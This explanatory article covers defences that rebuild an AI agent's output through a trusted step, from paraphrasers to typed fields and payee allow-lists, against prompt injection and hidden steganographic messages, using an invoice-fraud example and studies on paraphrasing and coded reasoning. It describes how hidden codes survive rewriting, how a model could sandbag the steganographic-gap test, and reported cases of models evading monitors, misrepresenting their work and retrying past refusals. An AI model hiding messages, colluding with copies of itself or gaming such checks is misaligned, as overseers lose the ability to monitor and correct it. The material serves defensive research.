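# Rebuilding a model's output through a trusted process before it is used

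## What it means to rebuild an output instead of using it directly

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, which by itself changes nothing outside the conversation. Developers turn the model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks, by adding ordinary software that treats certain parts of its text as requests and acts on them. Some developers add a step before anything acts on the text, in which a second model or an ordinary program rewrites it, reduces it to a few fixed fields, or turns it into a request that a set of rules can check. The input to this step is untrusted output, meaning text, code or a proposed action from a model that someone may have manipulated or that may be hiding something. The model, program or rule set that does the rebuilding or checking is the trusted process, which developers assume is not helping the attacker.

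### How a model acts through tools

A tool is an operation that a developer lets the model request, such as searching a mailbox or paying a bill. The request, called a tool call, consists of the tool's name and a value for each of its fields. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits the request. The application's code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents the same division for the models it hosts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break the cycle into six steps. The agent receives instructions from its developer and its user, may fetch documents from a database, may reason about what to do next, and generates a tool call. Software then executes the call, and the result is added to everything else the model has read before the cycle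 repeats.

The model's request and the resulting action are always separate steps. The simplest agent does nothing between them and runs any well-formed call. The developer's description of the tool specifies the format of a call, so a payment tool can reject an amount that is not a number, but this format check can't catch a number that is wrong.

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its bills. A supplier, Harrow Paper, has delivered goods worth $1,840, but an email arrives in Harrow's name with invoice 20417 for $4,840. The agent reads it and proposes a payment in a tool call that gives a payee, a bank account, an amount and a short note for the ledger. If the software executes the call as written, the company overpays by $3,000. If the email had given a new bank account, the money would have gone there. If it had also told the agent to forward the company's supplier list, the agent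 might have added a second call, and the software would have run that too.

A payment can go wrong without any attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces that were deliberately made difficult with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The unauthorised-transaction rate was 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, and 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra. A written policy on when to stop and ask the user reduced the rates to 7.4% and 4.3%.

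### A misled model and a model that hides something

Prompt injection diverts a model from the user's task through instructions planted in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Wang and colleagues trace the vulnerability to a lack of separation between commands and data. Conventional programs can receive the two through separate channels, but an agent's model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and an outsider's email as one continuous text. Markers between the parts help the model tell them apart but don't guarantee that it will.

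Attackers already use prompt injection to target payments. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October 2026, Sublime Security described an invoice-fraud campaign that added prompt injection aimed at email agents. The invoices were for about $88,000 each and typically went to financial controllers, according to Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. The messages looked like ordinary fraud to a person but also contained hidden instructions for agents.

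Models have become much better at ignoring such instructions. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach their goal. On a set of 1,810 attacks curated by the testing firm Gray Swan, OpenAI put the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the figure on Gray Swan's test was 2.0%, and no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 gives similar or better results on every prompt injection test it covers. These results weaken the case for elaborate safeguards around low-stakes tasks, but they leave the question open for payments, because fraudsters send attacks in bulk. Microsoft (2026) observed one campaign of over a million emails, each impersonating a chief executive and asking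 the accounts department to pay nearly $50,000. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

Even with no outsider involved, the model itself may conceal information or intentions, for instance because training has given it an aim its developers did not want. The evidence is more about whether models can do this than whether they tend to. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra, so Astra, the newer model,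 was more honest in that test even though it is harder to monitor.

The two threats need different remedies. An injected email does its damage when a model reads it, so a designer can keep it away from the model that chooses the actions and still trust that model. If the model itself can't be trusted, shielding it from emails doesn't help, and the designer has to limit how freely it can choose its output. In the Harrow payment, such a model could propose the correct payee and amount but word the ledger note so that another copy of the model, reading the ledger next month, recovers a message that no accountant would notice.

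### The same payment under three safeguards

Suppose the company puts a paraphraser, a second model that rewords text while keeping its meaning, between the agent and the bank. Any message that depended on the original wording of the ledger note is probably lost. The request to pay Harrow Paper $4,840 keeps the same payee and amount, because a paraphraser that altered the figure would be useless for paying bills. The paraphraser might also preserve the meaning of a planted instruction, and because it is a language model reading untrusted text, an attacker can target it directly.

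The company could instead accept only a typed message, limited to numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The agent could then pass on an invoice number and an amount, such as 20417 and 4,840, and a program would look up the payee and the bank account in the company's own records. This removes far more, because the message has no ledger note to hide anything in, no field for a new bank account, and no way to ask for the supplier list. The agent's amount still goes through, because the program needs it.

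The company could instead leave the tool call unchanged and have a program check the payee and account against an approved list, which is a simple form of permission check. The program would block a payment to a stranger's account, but it would let the $4,840 payment go out because Harrow Paper is on the list.

Combining the three does not correct the false amount, because each keeps the content the task needs and the amount is part of that content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent gathers the month's invoices and emails them to an accounting department. In the paper's safer design, a separate model reads each file and may answer only whether it contains an invoice. A malicious file can still cause a false "yes", but the injection gives the attacker no extra advantage,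 since supplying a real invoice would have had the same result. The paper also shows that fixing the list of actions in advance has a comparable limit. An agent told to email today's schedule to the boss will send one email to the boss whatever the calendar contains, but a planted calendar entry can change the content of that email.

The remaining risk is ordinary deception. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that spotting a well-made attack has become as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested defences that had cut the success rate of planted instructions to between 0.0% and 0.7%. Against the same defences, false data passed off as trusted data still succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

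A second source can expose Harrow's false amount. The company ordered $1,840 worth of paper, so a program that compares the invoice with the purchase order will find the difference, provided the attacker cannot edit the order. Where no second source exists, a limit can at least cap the loss. OpenAI compares this to customer service, where an employer expects some customers to fool the staff and therefore uses a separate system to limit the refunds they can give.

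### Counting what can still get through

Bits measure how much hidden information a model can still send. A free choice between two equally likely options can carry one bit, and a free choice among 2^n equally likely options can carry n bits, so eight options can carry three. If the company has 64 approved payees and the model may pick any of them, its pick can carry six bits. If a ledger note has 30 places where either of two words would do equally well, the note can carry 30 bits beyond its plain meaning, because it has 2^30 (over a billion) possible versions that an accountant would read the same way.

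A choice carries less information on average if the options are not equally likely and the sender keeps to their usual frequencies to avoid notice. The average, in bits, is the sum over all options of p × log₂(1/p), where p is an option's probability. For example, a yes-or-no field that is normally "yes" nine times in ten carries about 0.47 bits on average.

To hide information in a value, the model must also be free to choose it. A program that accepts only the exact sum on the purchase order gives the model no choice, so the amount can carry no hidden bits. A program that tolerates a difference of up to 50 cents either way leaves 101 acceptable amounts, which can carry about 6.7 bits. Bits add up across messages, so twenty such payments can carry a 128-bit encryption key. Hidden capacity is the number of bits a sender can still pass secretly through the rebuilding step, and it means little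 unless we know how often the step runs.

The bit count also doesn't measure harm. Choosing $4,840 over $1,840 takes a single bit and costs the company $3,000. Capacity is a good guide to how much a model could leak, but for an injected payment, which choice the attacker controls matters more.

### Rebuilding compared with approving or blocking

Many safeguards only approve or reject. A detector scans incoming text for attacks, a user clicks to confirm, or a second model reviews a command before it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues grant that detectors make attacks harder but say they offer no guarantee, and they warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Unlike rebuilding, these checks let an approved output through exactly as the model wrote it, so a ledger note that looks harmless keeps all 30 of its hidden bits. A paraphraser disturbs those bits even if nobody suspects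 the note, but it also rewrites honest notes, which a yes-or-no check would have left intact.

A refusal is usually visible to the model, which can then try again. In Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a second model blocks commands it judges unsafe and tells the first model it has done so. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a refusal, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying something similar.

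The approved-payee list by itself is a yes-or-no check. It comes close to rebuilding if the program takes the payee's name from the tool call and builds the bank transfer itself, using the account number from the company's files. The account number the model wrote then never reaches the bank.

### Four questions for each design

Evaluating any such system starts with identifying what passes through it, including the content the task needs, whether true or false, and any leftover capacity to carry hidden information. The next step is to identify what the rebuilding removes, and whether the design guarantees that removal or only achieves it most of the time. For example, a program that accepts only two numbers can never forward a sentence, but a paraphraser may not remove a planted instruction.

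Rebuilding an output also costs money, adds delay and reduces utility, the share of legitimate tasks the system completes. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection and found none that combined trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Those that controlled actions at the point of execution often cost as much as three times the baseline, or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a database assistant that never receives the results of its queries cannot check whether they answer the user's question.

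The designs also differ in what must be trusted for them to work. A paraphraser requires trusting a whole second model, which must not be manipulated by the text it rewrites or cooperate with the model that wrote it. The payee list requires trusting a short program, the company's records, and everyone who can edit them.

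## A weaker model rewrites a stronger model's text

In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), Roger and Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research were the first to measure how well paraphrasing defends against hidden messages. They had GPT-3.5 reword answers that GPT-4 had written, then checked how much hidden information a receiver could still recover. The method is less dated than the figures, which come from a study of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long superseded.

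Roger and Greenblatt worried that training could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Developers reward correct answers and sometimes penalise reasoning that users dislike, so a model might learn to keep the useful reasoning but conceal it in its choice of words. To show that this could work, they trained GPT-3.5 to agree with each user's politics, which it could infer only through a small calculation on the user's biography. The model matched the user's view 54% of the time when it answered directly, and 80% when it was taught to open with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a result of the calculation. Nothing in the answer revealed the flattery. GPT-3.5 failed to learn this skill in two of six training runs.

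Rewording the opening sentence before the model read it back would probably have stopped the trick from working. Developers also paraphrase users' prompts to disrupt jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules), but the paraphraser here rewrites a model's output to protect its readers.

### Why the paraphraser has to be weak

A paraphraser that can read a hidden message may preserve it as part of the text's meaning. If it also shares the stronger model's goals, it may do so deliberately. Roger and Greenblatt therefore want a paraphraser too weak to read and preserve a hidden message. Developers can trust such a model because it lacks this ability, even if they don't know its goals.

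Rewriting with a weaker model is useful only if it doesn't ruin good answers. Rewording a text is often easier than writing it, so a model that could not have solved a maths problem may still be able to restate the solution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stood in for a future pair of models in which only the stronger one can hide messages.

A paraphraser that is too weak to collude can still leak a message, because it may copy one that it fails to recognise. An invented acronym, for example, looks much like a real one, and a careful paraphraser leaves real acronyms unchanged. The message gets through when the attacker's model spots it and the paraphraser doesn't. If the message has n bits and each model independently spots it a fraction q of the time, the capacity is about nq(1 − q) bits. For a 30-bit message, this peaks at 7.5 bits when q is one half.

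### How the test works

The test takes a question and a random string of bits, and runs in four steps:

1. An encoder answers the question and hides the bits in the answer.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder, which knows the hiding scheme, reads the rewritten answer and tries to recover the bits.
4. A judge scores the answer before and after rewriting.

Without the scores, an encoder could win by filling its answer with code, and a paraphraser could win by deleting everything. Roger and Greenblatt assume that training would remove a model whose hidden messages made its answers visibly worse, so they also compare the encoder's answers with those of a model that hides nothing.

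The researchers wrote the encoders and decoders as programs instead of training a model to hide messages. The programs could call language models any number of times, and each encoder and decoder could share a scheme fixed beforehand. A real model would have to do much of this work internally and might have had no chance to agree on a code. If the programs are at least as good at hiding messages as the model, the test gives an upper limit on what the model could get past the paraphraser. That assumption may fail for much stronger models, which could exploit regularities in language that no human programmer would think of.

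Two of the encoders adapted watermarking, a technique that slightly shifts the probabilities of words so that software can later recognise a model's text. They needed direct access to those probabilities, so they ran on Llama 2. The other encoders gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 written instructions to put the message in an invented name, an irrelevant detail, the opening sentence, or wherever the model chose. The paraphraser was weaker than the writer in only some of the tests, and in the Llama 2 tests it was stronger.

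GPT-3.5 paraphrased answers in two ways. In the plain version, it saw only the answer and had to keep all the information. In the context-aware version, it also saw the question and had to keep only what was relevant to the question, so it could drop a stray remark that the plain version would keep in different words.

The researchers also gave the paraphraser the advantage of going second. They reasoned that a developer could freeze the writing model and only then train a paraphraser against it, so they left out tricks aimed at one particular paraphraser, including jailbreaks. The test therefore covers hidden messages but not prompt injection, such as an email that tells the paraphraser to copy a passage word for word.

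### From decoded messages to bits

The simplest thing to record is how often the decoder recovers the whole message. Call that fraction f, and let n be the length of the message in bits. Before decoding, the receiver faces 2^n equally likely messages, which amounts to n bits of uncertainty. Assume that a failed decoding is a random wrong message. After decoding, the true message is the decoded one with probability f, and each of the other 2^n − 1 messages has an equal share of the remaining probability, 1 − f. The p × log₂(1/p) sum gives the uncertainty that is left, and subtracting it from n gives the hidden capacity:

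C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2^n − 1)/(1 − f))

C equals n when every message arrives (f = 1) and is zero when the decoder does no better than chance. For a 30-bit message that arrives 5% of the time, the two subtracted terms are about 0.22 and 28.57, so C is about 1.2 bits.

In this example, that average comes from losing 19 messages in 20 and receiving one complete. If a sender repeats the same 30 bits in 20 answers, and the losses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one copy survives. The receiver must still work out which copy is the good one, so the capacity is 1.2 bits, below the 1.5 bits given by 5% of 30.

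The formula also gives no credit for near misses. A decoder that gets 29 of the 30 bits right scores the same as one that learned nothing, so the formula underestimates capacity. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates, which made little difference to their results.

### What got through, and at what cost

The test used 256 questions from AlpacaEval, a varied set of instructions such as "describe the benefits of exercise", and 254 from AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice maths problems that models answer with worked reasoning. Llama 2's answers contained an average of 783 bits of entropy on AlpacaEval and 521 on AQUA-RAT. Entropy roughly measures how much free choice went into an answer, so answers to both sets leave plenty of room to hide information.

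Several encoders hid multiple bits of information in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them conveyed less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the encoders that most damaged the quality of their answers conveyed more than 1 bit. The researchers attach two conditions to the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte. The paraphraser must see the question, and a separate check must penalise abnormal answers.

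Whether 3 bits per kilobyte is low enough depends on how much text is sent. At that rate, a model would need about 43 kilobytes of text to send a 128-bit encryption key. If a ledger note has 100 characters, that is more than 400 notes, but two agents that exchange long reports and code could send the key in far fewer messages. A megabyte would carry 3,000 bits, enough for about 375 characters of plain text.

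The judge, GPT-4, compared each answer with a reference answer, and the score was the share of comparisons won by the model's answers. On AlpacaEval, paraphrasing reduced the scores of ordinary GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers by 8%. On AQUA-RAT, the loss was very small compared with the gap between the two models. Some of the difference between the benchmarks comes from the kind of text, since a maths solution depends on a few essential steps that rewording preserves, while the quality of an open-ended answer depends more on its phrasing.

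The AQUA-RAT scores measured how good the reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was right, so they could miss serious damage such as a changed answer. One example in the paper is about the probability of drawing a king and then a heart from a pack of cards. The original answer multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20. The paraphrase corrects the multiplication and gets 1/208, which is also wrong, since the true probability is 1/52. A reader who saw only the paraphrase would not know that the number had changed. In the Harrow payment, a similar correction could result in the wrong sum being sent.

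At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4 added about 5% to the cost of an answer. Delay was a bigger problem. GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4, so paraphrasing made the wait 50% longer. Both figures depend on the gap in price and speed between the two models. A much smaller paraphraser would be cheaper and faster but would lose more of what the stronger model wrote. The researchers expected the loss in quality to be negligible for many uses in programming, planning, medicine and law, but larger where exact wording matters, as in poetry.

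### Paraphrasing compared with starting again

A context-aware paraphraser is given the question as well as GPT-4's answer, so it could in principle ignore that answer and write its own. This would remove any hidden message, but it would also remove the stronger model's insight, leaving little reason to use GPT-4.

Roger and Greenblatt checked for this on AQUA-RAT, where GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3.5. They compared paraphrasing with four cruder ways of discarding GPT-4's wording. The first kept only the final answer, and the second put the same stock reasoning in front of every answer. In the third, GPT-3.5 wrote new reasoning with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 wrote new reasoning without seeing that answer, and the researchers then replaced its final answer with GPT-4's.

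Context-aware paraphrasing beat all four and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, so the weaker model was passing on reasoning that it could not have produced itself. This is the main argument for paraphrasing over regeneration, but it is also why some risk remains. Regeneration from scratch keeps only the stronger model's choice among five answer options, which can carry at most 2.3 bits. A paraphraser has to preserve whole arguments, and it can't always distinguish the parts that are essential to an argument from those the stronger model was free to vary.

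### Text that a weak model cannot rewrite

In some cases, the paraphraser can interpret the text but cannot write an alternative. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number for use in cryptography. A weak model might recognise that the number could hold a message, since the writer had so many primes to choose from, but might not be able to generate another. The same problem arises when a strong model illustrates an abstract idea with a well-chosen example. The choice can carry information, and the paraphraser may be unable to produce another example that works as well.

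In other cases, the paraphraser can't reliably tell which changes to the text are safe. Two consecutive operations in a program can sometimes run in either order, so their order can encode one hidden bit, and ten such pairs can encode ten. Checking that a swap is harmless can require a deep understanding of the whole program. Without that understanding, the paraphraser must either leave a possible message in place or risk breaking the program.

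Even the Harrow ledger note can contain something of this kind. If the agent adds a six-character reference code drawn from 32 letters and digits, the code can carry 30 bits, as much as all the word choices in the earlier example. A paraphraser cannot tell whether the code is genuine, and changing a genuine code would corrupt the company's records. The company would do better to have its accounting program issue the code.

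The researchers themselves propose a similar remedy, an evaluator that penalises the writing model for text that is hard to paraphrase or understand. The evaluator could require primes from a well-known cryptographic library, or the most familiar example of an idea, such as the first one on the idea's Wikipedia page. For programs, it could enforce coding standards that leave fewer choices open. All of these rules restrict what the model can write, so honest answers also become somewhat less varied.

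In a test of a simple form of the idea, GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious each answer looked. The ratings ruled out blatant uses of invented acronyms. An improved encoder then checked its own answers for suspiciousness and substituted an innocent answer when it predicted a penalty. It still got an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser, with no suspiciousness penalty and only a small loss of quality. GPT-3.5 did both the writing and the paraphrasing, so the result doesn't show what a stronger writer could have managed.

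The researchers also expected the problem to grow if the best models become far more capable than the best model that can't hide messages. A developer would then have to choose between a paraphraser that spoils the work and one that might understand the coded messages.

### Measurements on newer models

Newer models can learn to hide messages with modest training. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, gave an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a hiding scheme and rewarded it for using the scheme without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Within about a hundred training steps, it learned to hide values from its prompt almost perfectly. Roger and Greenblatt had feared that models would also carry out calculations inside the hidden text, but this model's accuracy at that was still 69% after 760 steps, where guessing would give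 50%. It did learn hidden calculation on one task whose answers involved many arbitrary choices.

These results suggest that secret messages between copies of a model are a nearer danger than secret reasoning. They also make a suitable weak paraphraser harder to find. This model is small by current standards but quickly learned to send secret messages, so choosing a small paraphraser is not enough. The paraphraser must also have had no training that would teach it the writer's code.

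Three studies from 2026 measured how well paraphrasing works on current or recent models. In all three, the paraphraser was about as capable as the writer, so they don't show whether a weaker paraphraser would do better or worse.

In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) hid short messages in the worked reasoning of four open models, one bit per step. One version encoded each bit as the presence or absence of certain stock phrases. After paraphrasing, a receiver recovered the entire message 12% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and question type. The highest rate came from science questions, where the messages averaged 4.4 bits. By the 2023 formula, that is about 3.5 bits per answer, well above the old limit of 2. The phrases probably survived because they had a meaning of their own. A paraphraser that rewords "let's check" will usually still say that a check is taking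 place.

Paraphrasing did little harm to the reasoning in this study because the changes were light. Models working from the original and paraphrased versions reached the right answer about equally often, within roughly 1 percentage point. Messages carried by the choice of content survived paraphrasing even better than those carried by stock phrases. Telling the paraphraser exactly which habit of reasoning to even out reduced the share of these messages recovered in full by 58 to 72 points, but a defender would first need to know or guess that habit.

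Stronger rewriting removes more hidden signals but also does more damage to the text. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to signal an applicant's nationality in summaries of loan applications. They tried six signals, two each in formatting, wording and meaning, all of which a decoder could read perfectly before paraphrasing. Five were still readable after a mild instruction to paraphrase, with 84% to 100% accuracy.

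An aggressive instruction to disrupt every possible hiding place reduced the formatting and wording signals to between 38% and 74%. Little of those signals remained, since a reader could get about 70% from the applicants' finances alone. The two signals carried by meaning stayed at 95% and 100%. The instruction also damaged the content of 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the signal. In one case the paraphraser turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses, a twelvefold error. Vaguer wording also hid reasons for refusing a loan. When a separate model judged ordinary summaries, it rejected 59% of the applications it should have rejected, down from 67%. A paraphraser trained for the task did better in another of the study's experiments.

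This is a poor tradeoff for a company that rewrites payment notes. Unless the company has strong reasons to distrust the writing model, an error in one summary out of six is more likely to cause trouble than a bit of hidden information. The tradeoff improves if a program copies the figures separately and the paraphraser rewrites only the prose.

In the 2023 test, the writer also had no chance to adapt to the paraphraser, which may not be true in use. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents develop a code, which they used with 98.8% accuracy. Paraphrasing cut this to 45%, where guessing gives 25%, but pairs whose messages were paraphrased from the start still reached 75% to 87.5%. The agents learned from feedback on whether each exchange had succeeded, without any change to their weights, so freezing the writer before choosing the paraphraser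 did not stop it from adapting. To keep agents from adapting to the paraphraser, a developer would have to keep changing it or prevent the agents from learning which messages got through.

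## Rewriting reasoning to test whether its wording hides anything

Rewording can also test how far to trust a model's written reasoning, which developers read to catch misbehaviour. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each step builds on the text so far. If a tester rewords that text without changing its meaning and the model then does worse, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.

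Lanham and colleagues tried an early version of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). A second model reworded the first part of a model's reasoning, the original model continued from there, and they compared its accuracy with and without the change. The difference was small, so the exact wording seemed to matter little. But developers had not yet made heavy use of reinforcement learning on maths and programming, which rewards correct answers however the model reaches them. If a private code in its wording helped a model reach more correct answers, such training could reinforce it.

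One difficulty in repeating the test on a newer model is that changing the text while the model is working may distract it, even if the wording hid nothing. Anthropic saw signs of this in an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks cut its accuracy on maths problems by 7%, even though nothing was reworded.

### Anthropic's distillation test

In 2025, Roger, who had co-written the 2023 study of weak paraphrasers, developed a test at Anthropic that leaves the model undisturbed. It relies on distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's output, and has four steps:

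1. Collect reasoning that led to correct answers from a model that has been through reinforcement learning.
2. Have another model paraphrase it.
3. Take two copies of the base model, the version that existed before reinforcement learning, and train one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases.
4. Give both copies new problems and compare their scores.

The test assumes that any code arose during reinforcement learning, so the base model does not already use it. The copy trained on the original reasoning may learn the code, while the other copy is trained only on what remains after paraphrasing. If the original reasoning relied heavily on the code, the second copy should score lower. Each copy writes its own reasoning without interruption, in the style it has learned.

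Anthropic took 10,000 correct maths solutions from the early Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite them. The rewriting followed rules that standardised the style, and the wording also varied at random. Both measures should break a code in which, say, a numbered list means one thing and a bulleted list another. Two copies of a model, one trained on the original solutions and the other on the rewritten ones, scored almost the same on MATH, a set of competition problems. Four weaker base models scored much lower overall, but the version they were trained on also made little difference to their scores.

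Anthropic also tested whether the model needed its reasoning to answer well. It trained one copy to answer with no reasoning and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which gave that copy extra computation but no useful content. Both did poorly, so the model needed the content of the reasoning.

Roger also estimated how much a hidden code could add to the score if paraphrasing removed only part of its benefit. If paraphrasing removes a fraction r of that benefit and the two copies' scores differ by g points, the whole code added about g/r points. Roger thought r was very unlikely to be below 20%. If it was at least 20%, the code added at most five times the difference, or about 7 points, while written reasoning as a whole added more than 50. Roger acknowledged that this estimate is rough, because a small part of the visible reasoning might account for most of those 50 points.

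The result also comes from one subject and from a model with plenty of room to write. A compact code would be more useful to a model under pressure to be brief. Anthropic used the test again for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In April, Anwar and colleagues knew of no other frontier developer that had publicly reported an evaluation meant to rule out coded reasoning.

### Why either result can mislead

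Anwar and colleagues argue that neither a tie nor a drop in scores shows conclusively whether the reasoning contained a code. A tie could mean that there was no code, that the paraphraser preserved the code and both copies learned it, or that neither copy learned the code from a limited number of examples. A drop could mean that the paraphraser removed a code, removed honest steps, or wrote in a style that is harder to learn.

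One of Anthropic's examples contains this kind of damage. The model had correctly found that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and decided to check the calculation again. The paraphrase put "This is wrong" before the check. A copy of the model trained on such paraphrases then wrote the same words after its own correct results. The habit evidently did little harm to performance on MATH, since the scores stayed close. If the scores had fallen, though, they alone would not have shown whether the cause was the loss of a hidden code or false remarks of this kind.

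Because Anthropic's result was a tie, the possibility that a code survived the rewriting is a more serious worry than damage to honest reasoning. The loan-summary experiment was designed to check for this. Five of its six planted signals stayed readable after paraphrasing with a mild instruction adapted from Anthropic's prompt. The exception was the choice between active and passive sentences, which a decoder could then read no better than by guessing.

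The aggressive instruction replaced 68% to 84% of the pairs of neighbouring words, compared with 27% to 54% for the mild one, but it still left the signals carried by meaning in place. In one case, summaries described the same education and job as strengths for English applicants and as weaknesses for Welsh ones. The claim that an applicant is overqualified is itself the signal, so the paraphraser can't remove it while preserving the summary's meaning.

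This evidence is also limited, because Anwar and colleagues planted the signals by training a model on clear examples. A code that arose by itself might be messier and easier to break. They tested only the paraphrasing step and did not train new models on the paraphrased summaries. Their signal needed to carry only one bit, the applicant's nationality, which was enough to settle the loan decision. A code that replaced the reasoning in a long maths solution would have to carry many intermediate results, and losing a few could make the answer wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a tie between original and paraphrased reasoning can be misleading, but it gives little reason to think that Anthropic's was.

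### Measuring what two readers gain

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Anwar and colleagues propose testing for it by comparing how much a text helps two equally capable readers, only one of whom knows the code. If the text contains a hidden message, the reader who knows the code should gain more from it. Anwar and colleagues call this difference the steganographic gap.

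Let R₀ be the intended reader's score on some task without the text and R₁ its score with the text. Let T₀ and T₁ be the same scores for a trusted reader of similar ability that does not know the code. Then:

Gap = (R₁ − R₀) − (T₁ − T₀)

The normalised gap is the gap divided by the intended reader's benefit, R₁ − R₀. It is 0 when both readers benefit equally and 1 when only the intended reader benefits.

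Suppose the company in the Harrow example suspects that its agent's ledger notes secretly mark which invoices the agent knows to be false. It assembles 100 past payments, half of them for false invoices, and asks two models to identify the false ones. Without the notes, both models are right 50% of the time. With the notes, a copy of the agent is right 90% of the time and a trusted model 60%. The copy gains 40 points and the trusted model 10, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75. This is evidence of a code, even though the company cannot decode the notes.

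Unlike hidden capacity per answer, the gap measures only information that helps with the chosen task. The tester therefore has to guess what the hidden message is about and needs a task with known answers. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers unchanged. A trusted reader could still work out the maths answers, so the gap on that task was close to zero. When the task was to spot remarks about being tested, the same scrambling produced a large gap.

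The two readers also need to be similar in ability. A less able trusted reader may miss things that nobody hid, which creates a false gap. It can also make the gap negative, because it may learn more from a helpful text than a strong reader does. Anwar and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement with several trusted readers. If even the most capable of them cannot match the intended reader, a hidden message becomes a better explanation than a difference in ability. For the strongest models, though, a developer may have no trusted reader of equal ability.

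A more basic problem is that the intended reader may not cooperate. A model that recognises the test could ignore the hidden message and score badly on purpose, which would close the gap between its score and the trusted reader's. Anwar and colleagues reply that ignoring the text entirely would look suspicious, so the model would have to match the trusted reader's score, and testers can make that harder by keeping that reader's identity secret. The method also misses a message that takes effect only after the test, such as an instruction for next year.

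### The coin-flip experiment

To test whether the gap behaves as intended, Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a model to track a coin through a series of flips. The first reasoned in plain words. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third used two code words for each side, "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Each version then served as the intended reader of its own reasoning, and all three took turns as the trusted reader.

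When both readers were the same version, the gap was about zero. The third version gained 52 points of accuracy from its own reasoning, but the plain-word version gained only about 4 from the same text, a normalised gap of 0.92. The second version, which could decode two of the four code words, gained 37 points from that text, for a gap of 0.29. When the plain-word version read the second version's reasoning, the gap was 0.70.

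The trusted reader was missing two code words in each of the last two pairings, but one gap was more than twice the other. A reader that can already decode "Sun" and "Moon" can follow part of the text and perhaps infer the rest. Counting the unknown words would have predicted equal gaps, so how well a reader handles a code has to be measured.

When the researchers made two ordinary models reason for longer about text that used "Sun" and "Moon", the models also worked out the meanings more often, and the gap shrank. This is encouraging for simple codes, but few codes could be easier than one with two words and two possible meanings.

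### A paraphraser trained to close the gap

A paraphraser can close the gap between the intended reader and the trusted reader by destroying the message, so that the intended reader loses its advantage, or by making the message plain, so that the trusted reader can understand it too. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to make the message plain. The model paraphrased reasoning that used all four code words, and they rewarded it for a small gap and penalized it whenever its rewriting changed the intended reader's answer.

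The trained paraphraser almost eliminated the gap between the two readers: the trusted reader gained much more from the rewritten text, and the intended reader gained about as much as before. In practice, the paraphraser had learned to translate the text. A second paraphraser, trained for correct and unchanged answers but not rewarded for closing the gap, did not have this effect.

A translator of this kind helps people monitor a model but doesn't stop communication. If the company ran its ledger notes through one, an accountant might be able to read a secret message, but the copy of the agent it was meant for could still read it too. The company would still need someone to read the notes and act on them. Training the translator also required a cooperative intended reader and a task with known answers, and the researchers in this experiment had chosen the code themselves. A developer that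 only suspects a code would find this training harder to set up.

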